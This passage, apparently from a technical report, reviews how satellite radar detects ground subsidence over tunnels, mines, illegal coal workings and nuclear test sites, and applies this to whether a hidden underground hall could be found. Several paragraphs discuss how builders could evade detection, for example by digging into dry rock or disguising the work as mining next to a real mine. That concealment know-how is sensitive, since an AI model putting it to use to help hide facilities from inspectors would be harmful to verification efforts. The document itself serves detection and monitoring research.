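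The width of the dip suggests that groundwater loss caused it. Where the tunnel is about 50 metres deep, the trough formula for soft ground would put the edge of the dip some 75 metres from the centre line, but the measured sinking began about 500 metres away. Roccheggiani and colleagues attribute the movement to falling water pressure, made worse by the soft deposits and the weight of a large hospital complex.

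They also suggest that such measurements could trace a tunnel's route accurately even if its plans were secret. This is plausible in Genoa, because the ground sank fastest directly over the tunnel and the city's buildings provided almost continuous measurement points. The cone above the Swiss headrace tunnel would not have revealed the tunnel's route.

| Tunnel | Radar data | Sinking | Extent of the dip | What followed |
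|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headrace tunnel, Swiss Alps | 1995–1999 | About 4 cm in one year at one place and in two years at another | A trough along the tunnel and a round cone | About 1 cm of uplift |
| Gotthard Base Tunnel | ENVISAT, 2003–2010 | 1–12 mm a year | At least 2.5 km to one side, from ground surveys | Slowed or stopped in most places by 2016 |
| Vaðlaheiði, Iceland | Sentinel-1, 2015–2020 | 10 mm in the first year, then 5 mm a year | Part of a hillside | Still sinking in 2020 |
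| Fereggiano, Genoa | Sentinel-1, 2015–2018 | Up to 30 mm | About 500 m on each side | Stable after five to six months |

### Where the ground hardly moved

These tunnels are not a representative sample, because researchers write papers about mountains that sank but seldom publish radar maps of ones that stayed still. Engineers have also missed real movement, because they rarely survey the ground above deep rock tunnels. The Gotthard dip went unnoticed for about 20 years, even though it lay under a main road. Nobody knows what share of rock tunnels lower the surface by a centimetre or more.

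One way round the problem is to look at stretches of tunnel where the ground barely moved, even though it sank elsewhere along the same tunnel. Genoa's flood tunnel includes a 909-metre section dug in the 1990s, and the ground above it barely moved between 2015 and 2018. This is little evidence of how digging affects such rock, since any settlement would have ended long before. It does show that a finished tunnel can cause no ground movement detectable by satellite 20 years later.

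The Gotthard road tunnel is 16.9 kilometres long, but the large inflows came mainly from about 3 kilometres of it, in the granitic gneiss. Inflows in the layered gneisses to the north and south were several orders of magnitude smaller. The old Gotthard railway tunnel, dug between 1872 and 1881 a few kilometres to the east, crossed the same faults where they pass through layered gneiss, and little water flowed into it. There are no surveys from before that tunnel was dug, so it is not known whether the ground sank.

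Choosing a site is difficult because strong, massive rock is best for wide caverns, but at Gotthard the strong granitic rock contained the open, water-bearing faults. The faults there are on average 35 metres apart, so a site 320 metres wide, like the example hall's, would cross about nine. Most would carry little water, but a single pair supplied the 300 litres a second in the road tunnel.

Test drilling can reduce the risk but not remove it, because a dry core from a borehole is weak evidence that the whole site is dry. *Site-selection criteria for the Einstein Telescope* (2020), written for a planned underground gravitational-wave observatory, explains that rock in bulk usually lets through more water than an unbroken sample, because the water moves mainly through fractures. The flow depends on how wide the fractures are and how well they connect.

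Soil above the rock can settle even where the rock barely compresses. Zangerl and colleagues cite a tunnel in Oslo that lowered the surface by draining soft marine clay through cracks in the bedrock. The same might happen above a hall under a clay-filled valley, but not above one under a bare ridge.

A low water table protects more reliably against settlement, because dry rock has no water pressure to lose. Lützenkirchen notes that the water table in the Alps usually lies near the surface, except under ridges. A lower water table reduces both the average pressure drop and the thickness of wet rock above the hall, so the settlement is proportional to the square of the water table's height above the hall. The figures below again assume full drainage of the rock above the hall.

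| Height of the water table above the hall | Settlement at 30 GPa | Settlement at 10 GPa |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 7 mm | 20 mm |
| 100 m | 1.7 mm | 5 mm |
| 50 m | 0.4 mm | 1.3 mm |

If the groundwater stood 50 metres above the hall, drainage would matter less than the elastic movement. Builders who could dig into a dry ridge or under a desert with deep groundwater would largely avoid the problem.

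To keep water in the rock, builders can install a watertight lining or grout the cracks with cement or resin. A lining 200 metres below the water table must withstand 2 megapascals, or about 200 tonnes on every square metre, which a round tunnel can carry much more easily than a flat-roofed cavern. Near the Nalps dam, 13 litres a second entered one of the two railway tunnels, and after two months the flow was still 7 to 8 litres a second. Crews needed 100 working days of grouting to cut it to 3. The dam still settled by about 6 centimetres, though other stretches of the tunnel also drained the surrounding rock.

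When a tunnel is sealed matters as much as how tightly it is sealed. Water pressure along a fault can fall within days, so a lining installed at the end of a three-year excavation comes too late to stop the ground from sinking. The lining can restore some of the pressure, but the ground over the headrace tunnel regained only about a quarter of its lost height. To keep the surface still, crews would have to drill ahead to find each wet fault and seal it before blasting through.

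## Mines, including unlicensed ones

Underground coal mines cause some of the largest ground movements in the radar archives. In longwall mining, a common method in large coal mines, a machine cuts coal back and forth along a face that can be hundreds of metres long, under a row of hydraulic supports. As the face advances, the crew moves the supports forward and lets the roof behind them collapse. The rock layers above then bend down onto the rubble, and the surface sinks by decimetres or metres within weeks.

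Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal prediction of mining-induced surface subsidence*, studied a panel, or block, of coal in the Qinshui coalfield in northern China. The panel was 996 metres long and 176 metres wide, and lay at an average depth of 390 metres. Miners removed a layer 2.6 metres thick, and surveyors found that the ground above eventually sank 1.21 metres, nearly half the thickness of that layer.

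The coal panel has a volume of about 456,000 cubic metres, slightly less than the example hall's 500,000, and the hall is half as deep. Yet the elastic estimate for the hall, built as parallel caverns in strong, dry rock, is a dip of 1.9 millimetres, about one six-hundredth of the dip over the panel.

The difference comes mainly from what holds up the roof. If one of the hall's caverns collapsed, the pillars on either side would still carry most of the load. Behind the longwall face, no pillars support the 176-metre span, so the rock above sags across the whole width and compacts the rubble.

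### Sinking too fast to count

Zhou and colleagues describe the sinking of each survey point with an S-shaped curve:

w(t) = A / (1 + e^(−(t − t₀)/B))

Here w is the sinking after t days of mining, A is the final sinking, t₀ is the day on which the point sinks fastest, and B is a time in days that sets how abrupt the movement is. The fastest rate is A/(4B). One point above the panel had an A of 1,041 millimetres and a B of 5.7 days, so it sank by 46 millimetres a day at its fastest. It went from a tenth to nine tenths of its final sinking in about 25 days.

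Most of the Sentinel-1 images in the study are 24 days apart. In the worst 24 days, the point would sink by about 80 centimetres, which is more than 20 fringes along the line of sight. These fringes would be too close together to count. The study's parameters imply that the dip fades out about 230 metres, or 11 to 12 pixels, from the panel's centre line. Neighbouring pixels would therefore differ by about 5 centimetres along the line of sight on average, and phase unwrapping fails above 1.4 centimetres.

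The radar maps showed at most 122 millimetres of sinking, a tenth of what the surveyors measured. Zhou and colleagues explain the shortfall with a stricter limit than the one above. They put the theoretical limit for each pair of images at one fringe, or 28 millimetres, of difference in sinking between neighbouring pixels 20 metres apart. At the average coherence of 0.5, noise reduces this to 8 millimetres, which adds up to 88 millimetres over 11 successive pairs. Because the limit applies to the difference between neighbouring pixels and not to the total sinking, a map can show more than 88 millimetres where the slope is gentle.

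Radar also missed most of the movement at the Bobrek coal mine in Poland. *High-Rate Subsidence Monitoring in the Bobrek mine* (Apanowicz, 2026) compared a year of radar measurements with data from satellite positioning receivers at five points where the ground was sinking fastest. The receivers recorded up to 403 millimetres, and the radar only 106. Apanowicz then used the receiver data to correct the radar map, which left errors of 126 and 172 millimetres at two points and no more than 22 at the others. This correction requires receivers on the site.

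Radar with a longer wavelength measures steep dips in the ground better. In *Large Gradient Subsidence Monitoring in Mining Area Based on LuTan-1 SAR Images* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recovered only the edges of the sinking areas in the Datong coalfield from Sentinel-1 data, but the whole of each area from LuTan-1, a pair of Chinese satellites that carry L-band radar.

The edges of the sinking area are enough to locate a mine. They show up as fringes around a patch of noise, a pattern that is easy to recognise and that few other things produce over farmland within a month. Rapid sinking therefore hardly hinders inspectors looking for a mine, though it is a problem for engineers who need the depth of the dip.

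### Mines that stand on pillars

Room-and-pillar mines are closer in design to the example hall. Miners cut a network of rooms and leave blocks of ore between them to support the roof. As long as the pillars last, the surface above usually sinks much less than it does over a longwall panel.

At the copper mines around Legnica and Głogów in south-western Poland, the surface has sunk a great deal despite the pillars. Antonielli, Sciortino and colleagues (2021), in *Tracking Deformation Processes at the Legnica Glogow Copper District (Poland)*, processed 411 Sentinel-1 images from October 2014 to April 2019 and found 30 dips between 500 metres and 2.5 kilometres across, some of which sank more than once. In several places the surface sank more than 70 centimetres in four years and seven months, or about 15 centimetres a year.

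Those totals come from adding up interferograms of consecutive images, which can follow fast movement to within about a centimetre. The persistent-scatterer method is more precise but miscounts phase cycles when the ground moves quickly. It measured rates of up to 50 millimetres a year and showed how far the slower sinking extended around the dips.

The ore lies 600 to 1,200 metres down. At the rock density assumed for the example hall, the pressure from the overlying rock there is 16 to 32 megapascals, three to six times the pressure at the hall. The miners blast the ore out, and the load damages the pillars. Instruments record more than 2,000 tremors a year in the district, with magnitudes from 0.9 to 3.5. When an overloaded pillar bursts, its load shifts to neighbouring pillars, which may then fail too. Antonielli and colleagues note that this can happen within hours or decades after miners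 leave, and that the dips did not coincide with the tremors. They could not tell whether current digging or decaying old rooms had caused the dips.

Pillars can also fail at depths shallower than the hall's. Around Ipswich in Queensland, miners left pillars in coal seams about 60 to 140 metres down. *Unveiling land uplift in Ipswich Queensland using InSAR* (Agha Karimi and Cook, 2025) describes two subsidence events there caused by pillar failure, but these pillars were coal, which is much weaker than granite.

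An old iron mine at Thil, in north-eastern France, is a better guide to ground over pillars that still stand. In *Presentation of the method and 1st results of the interferometric processing phase*, Cheaib, Raucoules and De Michele (2025) examined the ground above it for the French geological survey, BRGM. They used 443 Sentinel-1 images from November 2015 to April 2025. Most of the area moved by less than 1 millimetre a year, but parts of the mined ground sank by 2 to 3 millimetres a year.

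Large pieces of the roof fell in one chamber sometime between 2018 and 2020. Local people noticed nothing, and BRGM learned of the falls only when its staff inspected the mine. The radar data show no sign of them either. Trees and undergrowth left no persistent scatterers directly above the chamber, so the most precise method could not measure movement there. The small-baseline method covered the surroundings and found no movement. Cheaib and colleagues conclude that the surface probably moved too little or too slowly to be detected, by less than about 2 millimetres a year.

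One house north of the chamber did move. It was mostly stable before 2019, then began shifting away from the satellite at about 5 millimetres a year, and was still moving in 2025. It stands in a zone that mine-safety staff had already marked as risky, but nobody has established the cause. The study uses images from only one side, and its results are preliminary. It is still a useful precedent for the example hall, because an underground roof fall far worse than the owner of a computer hall would accept did not show up in nearly ten years of images.

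Ground movement may give some warning before a collapse reaches the surface. In March 2021 a sinkhole about 10 metres wide opened beside a commercial building in Saint-Étienne, above old coal workings. According to Cheaib and colleagues, existing radar maps show the ground there moving faster in the three months before the sinkhole opened.

### When closed mines flood

Miners must pump out groundwater while they work below the water table. After a mine closes, its owner usually stops the pumps and water fills the workings. The surface then rises, as it did over the Swiss headrace tunnel when some of the water returned. The surface recovers only part of its lost height, because collapsed and compacted rock does not return to its old shape.

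The water can take years to come back. At the Kazimierz-Juliusz coal mine in Poland, which closed in 2016, Cheaib and colleagues report that it rose by about 300 metres in eight years. Radar has recorded how such a recovery raised the ground above an abandoned coal mine that now supplies geothermal heat. In *Monitoring ground uplift in an abandoned mountainous coal mine*, Tomás Jover, Álvarez-Fernández and colleagues (2026) found that the ground began to rise in 2016 and levelled off after 2019, rising by less than 2 millimetres a year from then until 2023.

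Water can also cause damage as it returns. At Siersza, another Polish coal mine, more than 37 sinkholes have appeared since 2022, after the water reached shallow workings.

An old mine is an obvious place to hide a hall, but the operator would have to keep the chambers dry. The ground above them would then stay low while the ground over neighbouring flooded mines rose. If the mine had already flooded, pumping it out would probably make the surface sink again. Either pattern would be worth a closer look, though mine owners also pump to protect nearby towns and working mines, and some old mines were dry from the start.

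### The search for unlicensed mines

Illegal coal mining is the closest thing to a real test of finding a hidden excavation. The miners conceal their work, but the authorities have a list of permitted mines, and inspectors sometimes catch illegal miners and record where and when they dug.

Hu, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *An Underground-Mining Detection System Based on DInSAR*, designed a system to distinguish illegal mines from legal ones across a large coalfield. The system uses the shape, position and timing of ground subsidence. A working coal face produces a smooth oval bowl whose size depends on the depth and width of the panel, and the bowl moves as the face advances. Few natural ground movements have all these features. Hu and colleagues tested the system on a coalfield in Asia and judged it efficient and reliable.

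Xia, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Integration of D-InSAR and GIS technology for identifying illegal underground mining*, applied a similar idea to the Yangquan district of Shanxi, a coal-rich Chinese province. They combined radar maps of sinking ground with a geographic information system, software that stores maps in layers. An inspector can then look for sinking areas outside every licensed boundary, which may indicate illegal mining.

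Both systems can detect a subsidence bowl only if it is large enough to show up in ordinary interferograms. Some illegal miners around Yangquan work on a much smaller scale, digging inside their own houses to avoid inspectors. In one village, miners took more than 600 tonnes of coal from under houses in 2012 and 2013. *Combined PS-InSAR Technology and High-Resolution Optical Remote Sensing* (2023) describes an attempt to find such mines in another village, Shandi. Houses are excellent persistent scatterers, which makes their sinking easier for a satellite to measure.

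The researchers used 20 images from PALSAR, a Japanese L-band radar, taken between December 2006 and January 2011. They traced the outlines of buildings in satellite photographs and discarded radar points that did not fall on one. Of the remaining points, they kept those that had

- sunk by more than 10 millimetres between successive images,
- moved unusually far compared with other points within 100 metres, and
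- sunk by more than 80 millimetres in total.

This left five suspected mines. The researchers checked them against the local land authority's records, and two matched. They report an accuracy of 40 per cent and a detection rate of 66.67 per cent, but with so few mines these figures are less reliable than they seem.

| Reported figure | What it counts | Sites |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 40% | Suspected mines that matched official records | 2 of 5 |
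| Detection rate, 66.67% | Recorded mines that the method found | 2 of 3 |

The study does not state that the records contained three mines, but two detections give 66.67 per cent only if there were three. With samples this small, the true rates are very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 5 to 85 per cent for the accuracy (two out of five) and about 9 to 99 per cent for the detection rate (two out of three).

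The records are also an imperfect check on the method. The three unmatched sites may have been houses settling for ordinary reasons, or illegal mines that the authorities never found. If they were mines, the method was more than 40 per cent accurate. A mine that both the inspectors and the radar missed would not appear in either figure, so the detection rate may be too high. The researchers also chose the 10-millimetre threshold after looking at data from the same area, and nobody has reported how the same settings perform in a second village.

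At one of the two matches, the miners removed 476 tonnes of coal from a layer 2 metres thick and 170 square metres in area. That is 340 cubic metres, about 1/1,500 of the volume of the example hall. The radar dates for this mine were October 2009 to January 2011, and the official dates were August 2009 to October 2010. At the other match, the radar dates were also about two months late for both the start and the end. The images were at least 46 days apart, so closer agreement would have been partly luck.

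The suspected positions were about 50 metres from the recorded ones. According to the researchers, the house that sank most stood over the deepest part of the workings, while the records marked the entrance. An inspector with a radar map would therefore have to search the neighbouring houses for the entrance.

The method could detect such a small mine because the mine was shallow. Illegal workings are generally about 6 metres down, and the floor of this one was about 10 metres below its entrance. If the same 340 cubic metres of ground were lost at the depth of the example hall, and the surface sank in a cone-shaped dip 1 kilometre across, the centre would drop by only 1.3 millimetres.

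### Automatic detection

Searching a whole province by eye takes a long time, so several groups have trained software to do it. In August 2025, Chen, Wang and colleagues presented one such program in *Automatic Detection of Mining Subsidence using InSAR and YOLOv11 Model*. It uses YOLOv11, a neural network that draws boxes around objects in pictures. They trained it on interferograms of about 10,000 square kilometres around Yangquan, on which people had marked the sinking areas.

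The training material came from 50 Sentinel-1 images, which gave about 120 pairs. Rotating, flipping and scaling the pictures increased the number of samples to about 10,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. The program reached a peak F1 score of 0.83. This score combines precision, the share of the program's boxes that are correct, with recall, the share of marked areas that it finds:

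F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision and recall were equal, a score of 0.83 would mean that 17 of every 100 boxes were false alarms and that the program missed 17 of every 100 marked areas.

The score measures how closely the program agreed with the people who marked the pictures, not with records of what lay underground. If the program found a dip that they had overlooked, it would be counted as an error. The test pictures also came from the same district as the training pictures, so the program had probably seen many of the same dips on other dates. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they had not tried it outside the Shanxi mining area. The program learned to find sinking ground in general, so someone would still have to check each box against the licences.

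*Deep Learning Framework for Detecting Ground Deformation in the Built Environment* (2020) describes a neural network that searched a map of movement rates from the company SatSense, covering about 64 million measurement points across the United Kingdom. To help the network recognise slow movement, the researchers drew the fringes closer together, so that a slight dip produced more rings. The search found many coal-mining areas but only one case of subsidence from tunnelling, in London.

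### Applying the methods to a buried hall

Most of the filters described here for finding mines would reject a buried hall. Even if the example hall drained all the rock above it, in fractured rock with a stiffness of 10 gigapascals, the surface would sink by about 26 millimetres in total, well below the 80-millimetre threshold used at Shandi. In strong, dry rock the dip would be about a twentieth of a fringe, so a program that looks for rings would find none. Searchers could lower the thresholds, but they would get more false alarms.

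Comparing sinking ground with a map of permits would work for halls as well as mines if an honest authority keeps the map. Inspectors in Yangquan could rely on their own government's licences, but a foreign analyst looking for a state's secret hall could not, because that state could issue a mining licence for the site. Teague and colleagues already expect builders to pass off their digging as mining. A real mine next door would also help to hide the movement, because a dip of a few millimetres over the hall would be lost in a subsidence bowl more than a metre deep over a longwall mine.

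The collapsing ground that would hide the dip could also crack the hall's roof and let in water. The builders could reduce this danger by choosing a room-and-pillar mine in strong rock, where the pillars are sound and the owner intends to maintain them. But the surface over such a mine may barely move, leaving little movement to mask the dip.

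## Nuclear tests at Punggye-ri and Nevada

The European radar archive of the Nevada Test Site begins in April 1992, a few months before the United States ended the nuclear tests it had begun there in 1951. Vincent's team at Livermore compared images from 1992 to 1996 and found that the ground above old tests was still sinking. *New signatures of underground nuclear tests revealed by satellite radar interferometry* describes areas of subsidence a kilometre or more across, whether or not the explosion had left a crater. Some of these tests dated from the late 1960s, more than 20 years before the satellite's launch, according to Science News' *Blasts from the Past*.

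One of these dips lies over Junction, a test conducted at a depth of 622 metres on 26 March 1992. The cavity collapsed 29 hours later, but the collapse did not reach the surface. The first radar image dates from 24 April, four weeks after the explosion. *Modeling Collapse Chimney and Spall Zone Settlement* (Foxall, 2000) reports that over the next 14 months, an oval area about 2.4 kilometres long and 1.8 kilometres wide sank by up to 8 centimetres. If the dip was roughly a cone, its volume was about 90,000 cubic metres, 35 times that of Livermore's hypothetical dip over an underground facility. Science News reports five tests in the same area, so Junction may not explain all of the sinking.

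These results made radar attractive for monitoring a ban on nuclear tests. An agency could wait for seismometers to detect an explosion before collecting the images. According to Foxall, radar could locate a test to within a few tens of metres in an image covering 100 by 100 kilometres. The method also detected two Nevada tests of less than 20 kilotons (the force of 20,000 tonnes of TNT), although those images included movement during the explosions themselves. The dry desert ground helped by preserving coherence. The European team of Cong, Gutjahr and colleagues (2007) also found large areas of subsidence at the site.

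Nevada is therefore good evidence that analysts can detect underground activity afterwards, even without an image from before it. But rock shattered by a bomb can keep sinking for years, whereas the ground above the ice hockey hall at Gjøvik stopped moving after about 300 days.

Images from before and after an event can also date it. Buckley and colleagues combined 15 images of Lop Nor, China's nuclear test site, into a time series from 1996 to 1999. The ground had not moved significantly by 21 May 1996. A signal appeared in the image of 30 July. Bad weather had also affected that image, but the signal was still there in the next one, from April 1997. China had carried out a test nearby on 8 June. The researchers knew that date from published work, but the images alone would have placed the start of the movement within a ten-week period.

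### How an explosion lowers so much ground

The dip over Junction was much too wide to have been caused by rubble falling into the cavity. Foxall estimated that the cavity had a radius of 60 metres, that the column of collapsed rock above it was less than 100 metres in radius, and that heavily fractured rock extended about 300 metres from the explosion. The dip extended at least 900 metres from its centre.

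Foxall's explanation is spalling. The explosion sends a pressure pulse up through the rock. At the surface, the pulse reflects and travels back down as tension, which rock resists poorly. Layers near the surface break apart, rise briefly and fall back. The pieces no longer fit together exactly, and the gaps between them close over months or years as the pieces slide past one another.

To test this, Foxall modelled three possible sources of the sinking: a void closing at the top of the collapsed column, the fractured rock around the explosion compacting, and a broad, shallow zone of spalled rock settling. Only the spalled zone matched the width of the dip. To produce the dip, the gaps in that zone had to shrink by a total of less than 0.1 per cent of the zone's volume. Foxall calls the explanation speculative and warns that a mine collapse of similar size could produce a similar dip.

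Digging a hall doesn't cause spalling on this scale. So if Foxall is right, the broad dips in Nevada are no reason to expect similar ones over tunnels, though Livermore expected them on that basis in 2005.

### The test of January 2016

North Korea carried out six underground nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017 at Punggye-ri, in the mountains of the north-east. All but the first took place under Mount Mantap, which consists of granite or diorite beneath softer volcanic deposits and a cap of basalt. Its forests, snow and steep slopes make it much harder to study with radar than the Nevada desert.

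*Location and source characteristics* (Wei 2017) reports that the test of 6 January 2016 was the first since 1992 for which anyone measured ground movement by radar. The measurement came from ALOS-2, a Japanese satellite with an L-band radar. Sentinel-1 had also taken images, but the echoes had lost coherence at its shorter wavelength.

Wei could not tell whether the ground had moved in a landslide on the western slope, by up to 10 centimetres across a square kilometre, or had been lifted by the explosion. Wei attributes this ambiguity mainly to a shortage of images. Assuming uplift, Wei used the Mogi formula, corrected for the shape of the mountain, to locate the explosion to within 100 metres. The same calculation gave a depth of 420 to 700 metres, a cavity 23 to 27 metres in radius and a yield of 11.6 to 24.4 kilotons. The yield agrees with estimates from seismic waves, which gives some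 support to the uplift explanation.

A radar location for one test helps to locate the others. Data from 125 seismic stations located the September 2017 explosion with an error area of 110 square kilometres, according to *A multi-technology analysis of the 2017 North Korean nuclear test* (Gaebler, Ceranna and colleagues, 2019). Seismologists can measure the distance between two tests much more precisely, because the waves from both follow nearly the same paths. Gaebler and colleagues calculated the tests' relative positions to within 100 metres, then used the radar position of the January 2016 test to place all six on the map. If the radar had in fact recorded a landslide, all six positions would be shifted by the same amount.

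The Mogi formula also shows why a bomb moves the surface so much further than an excavation. Written in terms of the volume by which a cavity grows or shrinks, it becomes

surface movement = (1 − ν) × change in volume / (π d²)

An explosion makes its cavity by pushing the rock outwards, so the cavity's whole volume contributes to the movement of the surface. A cavity 25 metres in radius has a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres. At a depth of 560 metres, it would raise level ground by 5 centimetres, assuming the same Poisson's ratio as for the example hall. Diggers carry the rock away, so the surface responds only to the slight closing of the walls. The example hall is more than seven times as large as the bomb's cavity and much nearer the surface, but in the sphere model its walls close by only 165 cubic metres, which lowers the surface by 1 millimetre.

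### Measuring movement of several metres

On 3 September 2017 North Korea set off its largest bomb, which it described as a thermonuclear weapon. The ground moved too far for ordinary interferometry. With ALOS-2, one fringe is about 12 centimetres, so a movement of 3.5 metres along the line of sight would produce about 30 fringes. The same movement would produce more than 200 with TerraSAR-X, a German X-band satellite. Phase unwrapping fails when so many fringes are packed into a small area. The explosion also caused landslides and broke up the surface, which destroyed coherence.

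Gaebler and colleagues compared ALOS-2 images from 29 August and 12 September. Coherence averaged 0.6 over the whole area but fell below 0.25 over the centre of the mountain, where they discarded the data. Around the centre, they mapped movements of up to 10 centimetres towards or away from the satellite, across an area of about 3 by 4 kilometres. They also tried Sentinel-1 and TerraSAR-X, but neither gave usable phase at the centre, where the movement was largest. *Constraints on the location, depth and yield* reports that an Indian team measured up to half a metre of movement along the line of sight on the flanks.

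Wang, Shi and colleagues (2018), in *The rise, collapse, and compaction of Mt. Mantap*, measured the centre by a different method, pixel-offset tracking. The software takes a small patch of the first radar image and slides it across the second until the pattern of bright and dark spots matches best. The distance it slides is the distance the ground there has moved. Because the method compares the strength of the echoes, it has no phase cycles to count and can work where the phase has become useless.

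Each pair of images gives two measurements of ground movement, one along the line of sight and the other along the satellite's flight path. The flight path runs nearly north to south, and interferometry is almost insensitive to movement in that direction. Wang and colleagues used two ascending and two descending tracks, which gave them eight measurements to calculate the upward, eastward and northward movement at points 300 metres apart.

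Offset tracking is much less precise than interferometry. Its error is about a tenth of the image resolution. These TerraSAR-X images had a resolution of 0.45 metres along the line of sight and 1.1 metres along the flight path, so the errors are about 4.5 and 11 centimetres. Errors this large hardly matter for a movement of 3.5 metres, but they make the method unusable for the example hall, where the highest estimate of subsidence is 26 millimetres.

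### Explosion, collapse and compaction

The top of Mount Mantap spread outwards by up to 3.5 metres, and a zone in the middle sank by about half a metre. The ground moved furthest on the steep western and southern flanks. It moved almost horizontally, whereas a landslide would have followed the slope. Optical images showed debris flows, but Wang and colleagues judged them too small and too confined to existing channels to explain the widespread movement.

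The researchers then looked for an underground source that would produce the same pattern. A modelled sphere with a radius of 300 metres, representing the expanding cavity and the damaged rock around it, reproduced the horizontal movement. But it produced more uplift than the images showed, even when they allowed for part of the cavity collapsing immediately. They therefore added a larger volume of rock that compacted after the explosion.

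The explosion first pushed the mountain outwards. About eight and a half minutes later, something collapsed roughly 700 metres to the south, probably part of the tunnel system. The seismic waves from this collapse resembled the explosion's but were 60 times weaker and inverted, as expected from rock falling inwards. Over the following days the damaged rock compacted, mostly without producing seismic waves.

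The evidence for the third step is less direct than for the other two. The radar images cover the explosion and about a week afterwards, so they show the total movement but not its timing, and Wang and colleagues had to assume the shape of the compacting zone. One independent sign of slow movement is that the rock movement in their model corresponds to an earthquake of magnitude 5.5, while the seismic waves from the explosion correspond to only 5.24. The modelled movement therefore has about two and a half times the seismic moment, a measure of earthquake size, though this ratio depends on the stiffness they assumed for the rock.

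Wang and colleagues put the centre of the movement 450 metres below the summit, give or take 100 metres, but the bomb was probably deeper. They inferred a depth of 600 to 700 metres from the height of the tunnel entrance, since test tunnels slope gently upwards from the entrance to let water drain out. The strongest surface movement comes from rock breaking above the bomb, which could make the source look too shallow in the model.

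Combining this depth with the seismic waves gave a best estimate of 191 kilotons for the yield, within a full range of 120 to 304. Varying the depth between 350 and 550 metres changed the yield only from 171 to 209 kilotons, so most of the uncertainty came from the seismic data. Gaebler and colleagues obtained 160 to 400 kilotons from seismic waves, and thought the upper figure was probably too high.

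In *Parameter Inversion and 3D Deformation Monitoring Method of Underground Nuclear Explosion*, He, Kang and colleagues (2024) measured the movement again with a different satellite, ALOS-2. They counted fringes in its images of the flanks and used offset tracking over the rest. They found about 3 metres of horizontal and 1 metre of vertical movement. At 40 points compared with Wang's results, the typical difference was 0.68 metres east-west and 0.35 metres north-south. The two studies therefore agree on the general pattern, but individual points may be wrong by half a metre.

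| Study of the 2017 test | Radar method | Movement | Estimated depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | TerraSAR-X, offset tracking | Up to 3.5 m sideways, 0.5 m down | 450 ± 100 m |
| Gaebler and colleagues | ALOS-2, fringes | Up to 10 cm either way around the centre | About 600 m, from seismic waves |
| He and colleagues | ALOS-2, fringes and offset tracking | About 3 m sideways, 1 m up or down | About 550 m |

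### The nine months after the explosion

Wang and colleagues expected the rock to go on compacting, as it had in Nevada, where the ground at first sank by 1 to 7 centimetres a year. In *Measurement and analysis of surface deformation after the sixth nuclear explosion* (2019), Zeng, Zhou and colleagues at Peking University looked for this in 22 Sentinel-1 images taken from 10 September 2017 to 1 June 2018. Sentinel-1 had failed to measure the explosion itself, but all these images were taken after it, and most pairs spanned less than seven weeks.

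Coherence was still poor. The team accepted points with a coherence as low as 0.13 and found 547, about 1.5 per cent of the number possible at the map's 100-metre resolution. Most were on bare rock or in built-up areas.

In some places the ground first rose for about 12 days, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to heat and pressure left in the cavity. All the measured points then sank, the furthest by 181 millimetres along the line of sight. The sinking slowed or briefly reversed in winter, perhaps because water froze in the cracks and expanded. By late May 2018 the sinking had almost stopped. A small rise near the tunnel entrances coincided with North Korea's demolition of part of the site on 24 May, in front of foreign journalists.

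Some of this movement may not have been real, because every point in an area of 17 by 22 kilometres appeared to move at least 41 millimetres away from the satellite. Even the groups of points farther from the explosion appeared to sink by 95 to 148 millimetres. The website 38 North cites a rule, based on Soviet tests, that a 250-kiloton explosion permanently damages rock up to a kilometre away. Zeng and colleagues tried a model in which the effect weakened with distance, but distance explained little.

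Height explained much more, with the ground sinking further on ridges than in valleys. Zeng and colleagues attributed this to a thicker layer of weakened rock compacting under the ridges. But atmospheric delay also varies with height, and errors accumulated over many short-interval pairs could add false sinking. There were no ground measurements to show how much of the sinking was real.

The ground very likely settled somewhat after such a large explosion, but the 181 millimetres are an uncertain measure of it. Comparison with other test sites does not help much, because they behaved differently. Zeng and colleagues note that the ground in Nevada sank for years, while a later study of Lop Nor found unusual uplift. Nobody appears to have published a time series for Mount Mantap that continues past June 2018.

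### What the satellites recorded of the tunnelling

All the ground movement radar measured at Punggye-ri came from explosions or from rock they had broken. North Korean crews also dug tunnels there for years, and outside analysts followed that work mainly in optical satellite images. 38 North's *North Korea’s Punggye-ri Nuclear Test Site* (2017) describes mining carts moving between the West Portal, one of the tunnel entrances, and a heap of excavated rock beside it. 38 North's *New Evidence that North Korea Could Still Conduct Nuclear Tests at Punggye-ri* (2018) reports that the heap grew rapidly until at least early March 2018 and about a dozen carts stood on it in the latest image.

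No published radar study appears to have measured ground movement from the tunnelling alone. The closest is *Estimation of Earth Deformation Caused by the Nuclear Test* (Fiscante, Biondi and colleagues, 2021), which compares 13 images taken by the Italian COSMO-SkyMed satellites before the 2017 explosion and reports no significant subsidence. The study used offset tracking, so its result rules out only surface movement of decimetres or more.

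Other radar data cover periods of digging at the West Portal, but none isolates the effect of the digging. The European Union Satellite Centre made a map from ALOS-2 images taken between 29 August and 26 September 2017. It shows severe disturbance over Mount Mantap and none comparable around the South and West Portals. 38 North used the map to correct news reports that the whole test site had collapsed. But a month is too short to measure slow movement over a new tunnel, and the map was meant to show the effects of an explosion. Zeng's time series covers most of the later digging, but it would not reveal an extra few millimetres of movement over a tunnel.

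Test tunnels in strong rock should hardly move the surface anyway. A tunnel 4 metres wide and 400 metres down in the rock assumed for the example hall would lower the surface by about 0.01 millimetres through elastic closure if the rock stayed dry. Drainage could lower it further, as at Gotthard. The lack of a radar record of the digging is therefore consistent with deep openings in strong rock being hard to detect, but it is weak evidence about a hall with a far greater volume.

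Fiscante and colleagues also suggest that radar revealed a "hypothetical underground tunnel network" at the site. They inferred the network from how the ground moved after the explosion, not from movement caused by digging, so even if the tunnels are real, the method would need a nuclear explosion to reveal them. They did not check their result against a plan of the tunnels. Their map also shows the south side of the mountain rising by 50 centimetres, where Wang and colleagues found subsidence.

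### Fordow after the strike of June 2025

Analysts have also used radar to study Fordow, an Iranian uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, which the United States bombed on 22 June 2025. GEOAI, a group at Lebanon's National Center for Remote Sensing, first mapped where coherence had fallen after the strike. Such a map shows where something disturbed the surface, but not how far the ground moved.

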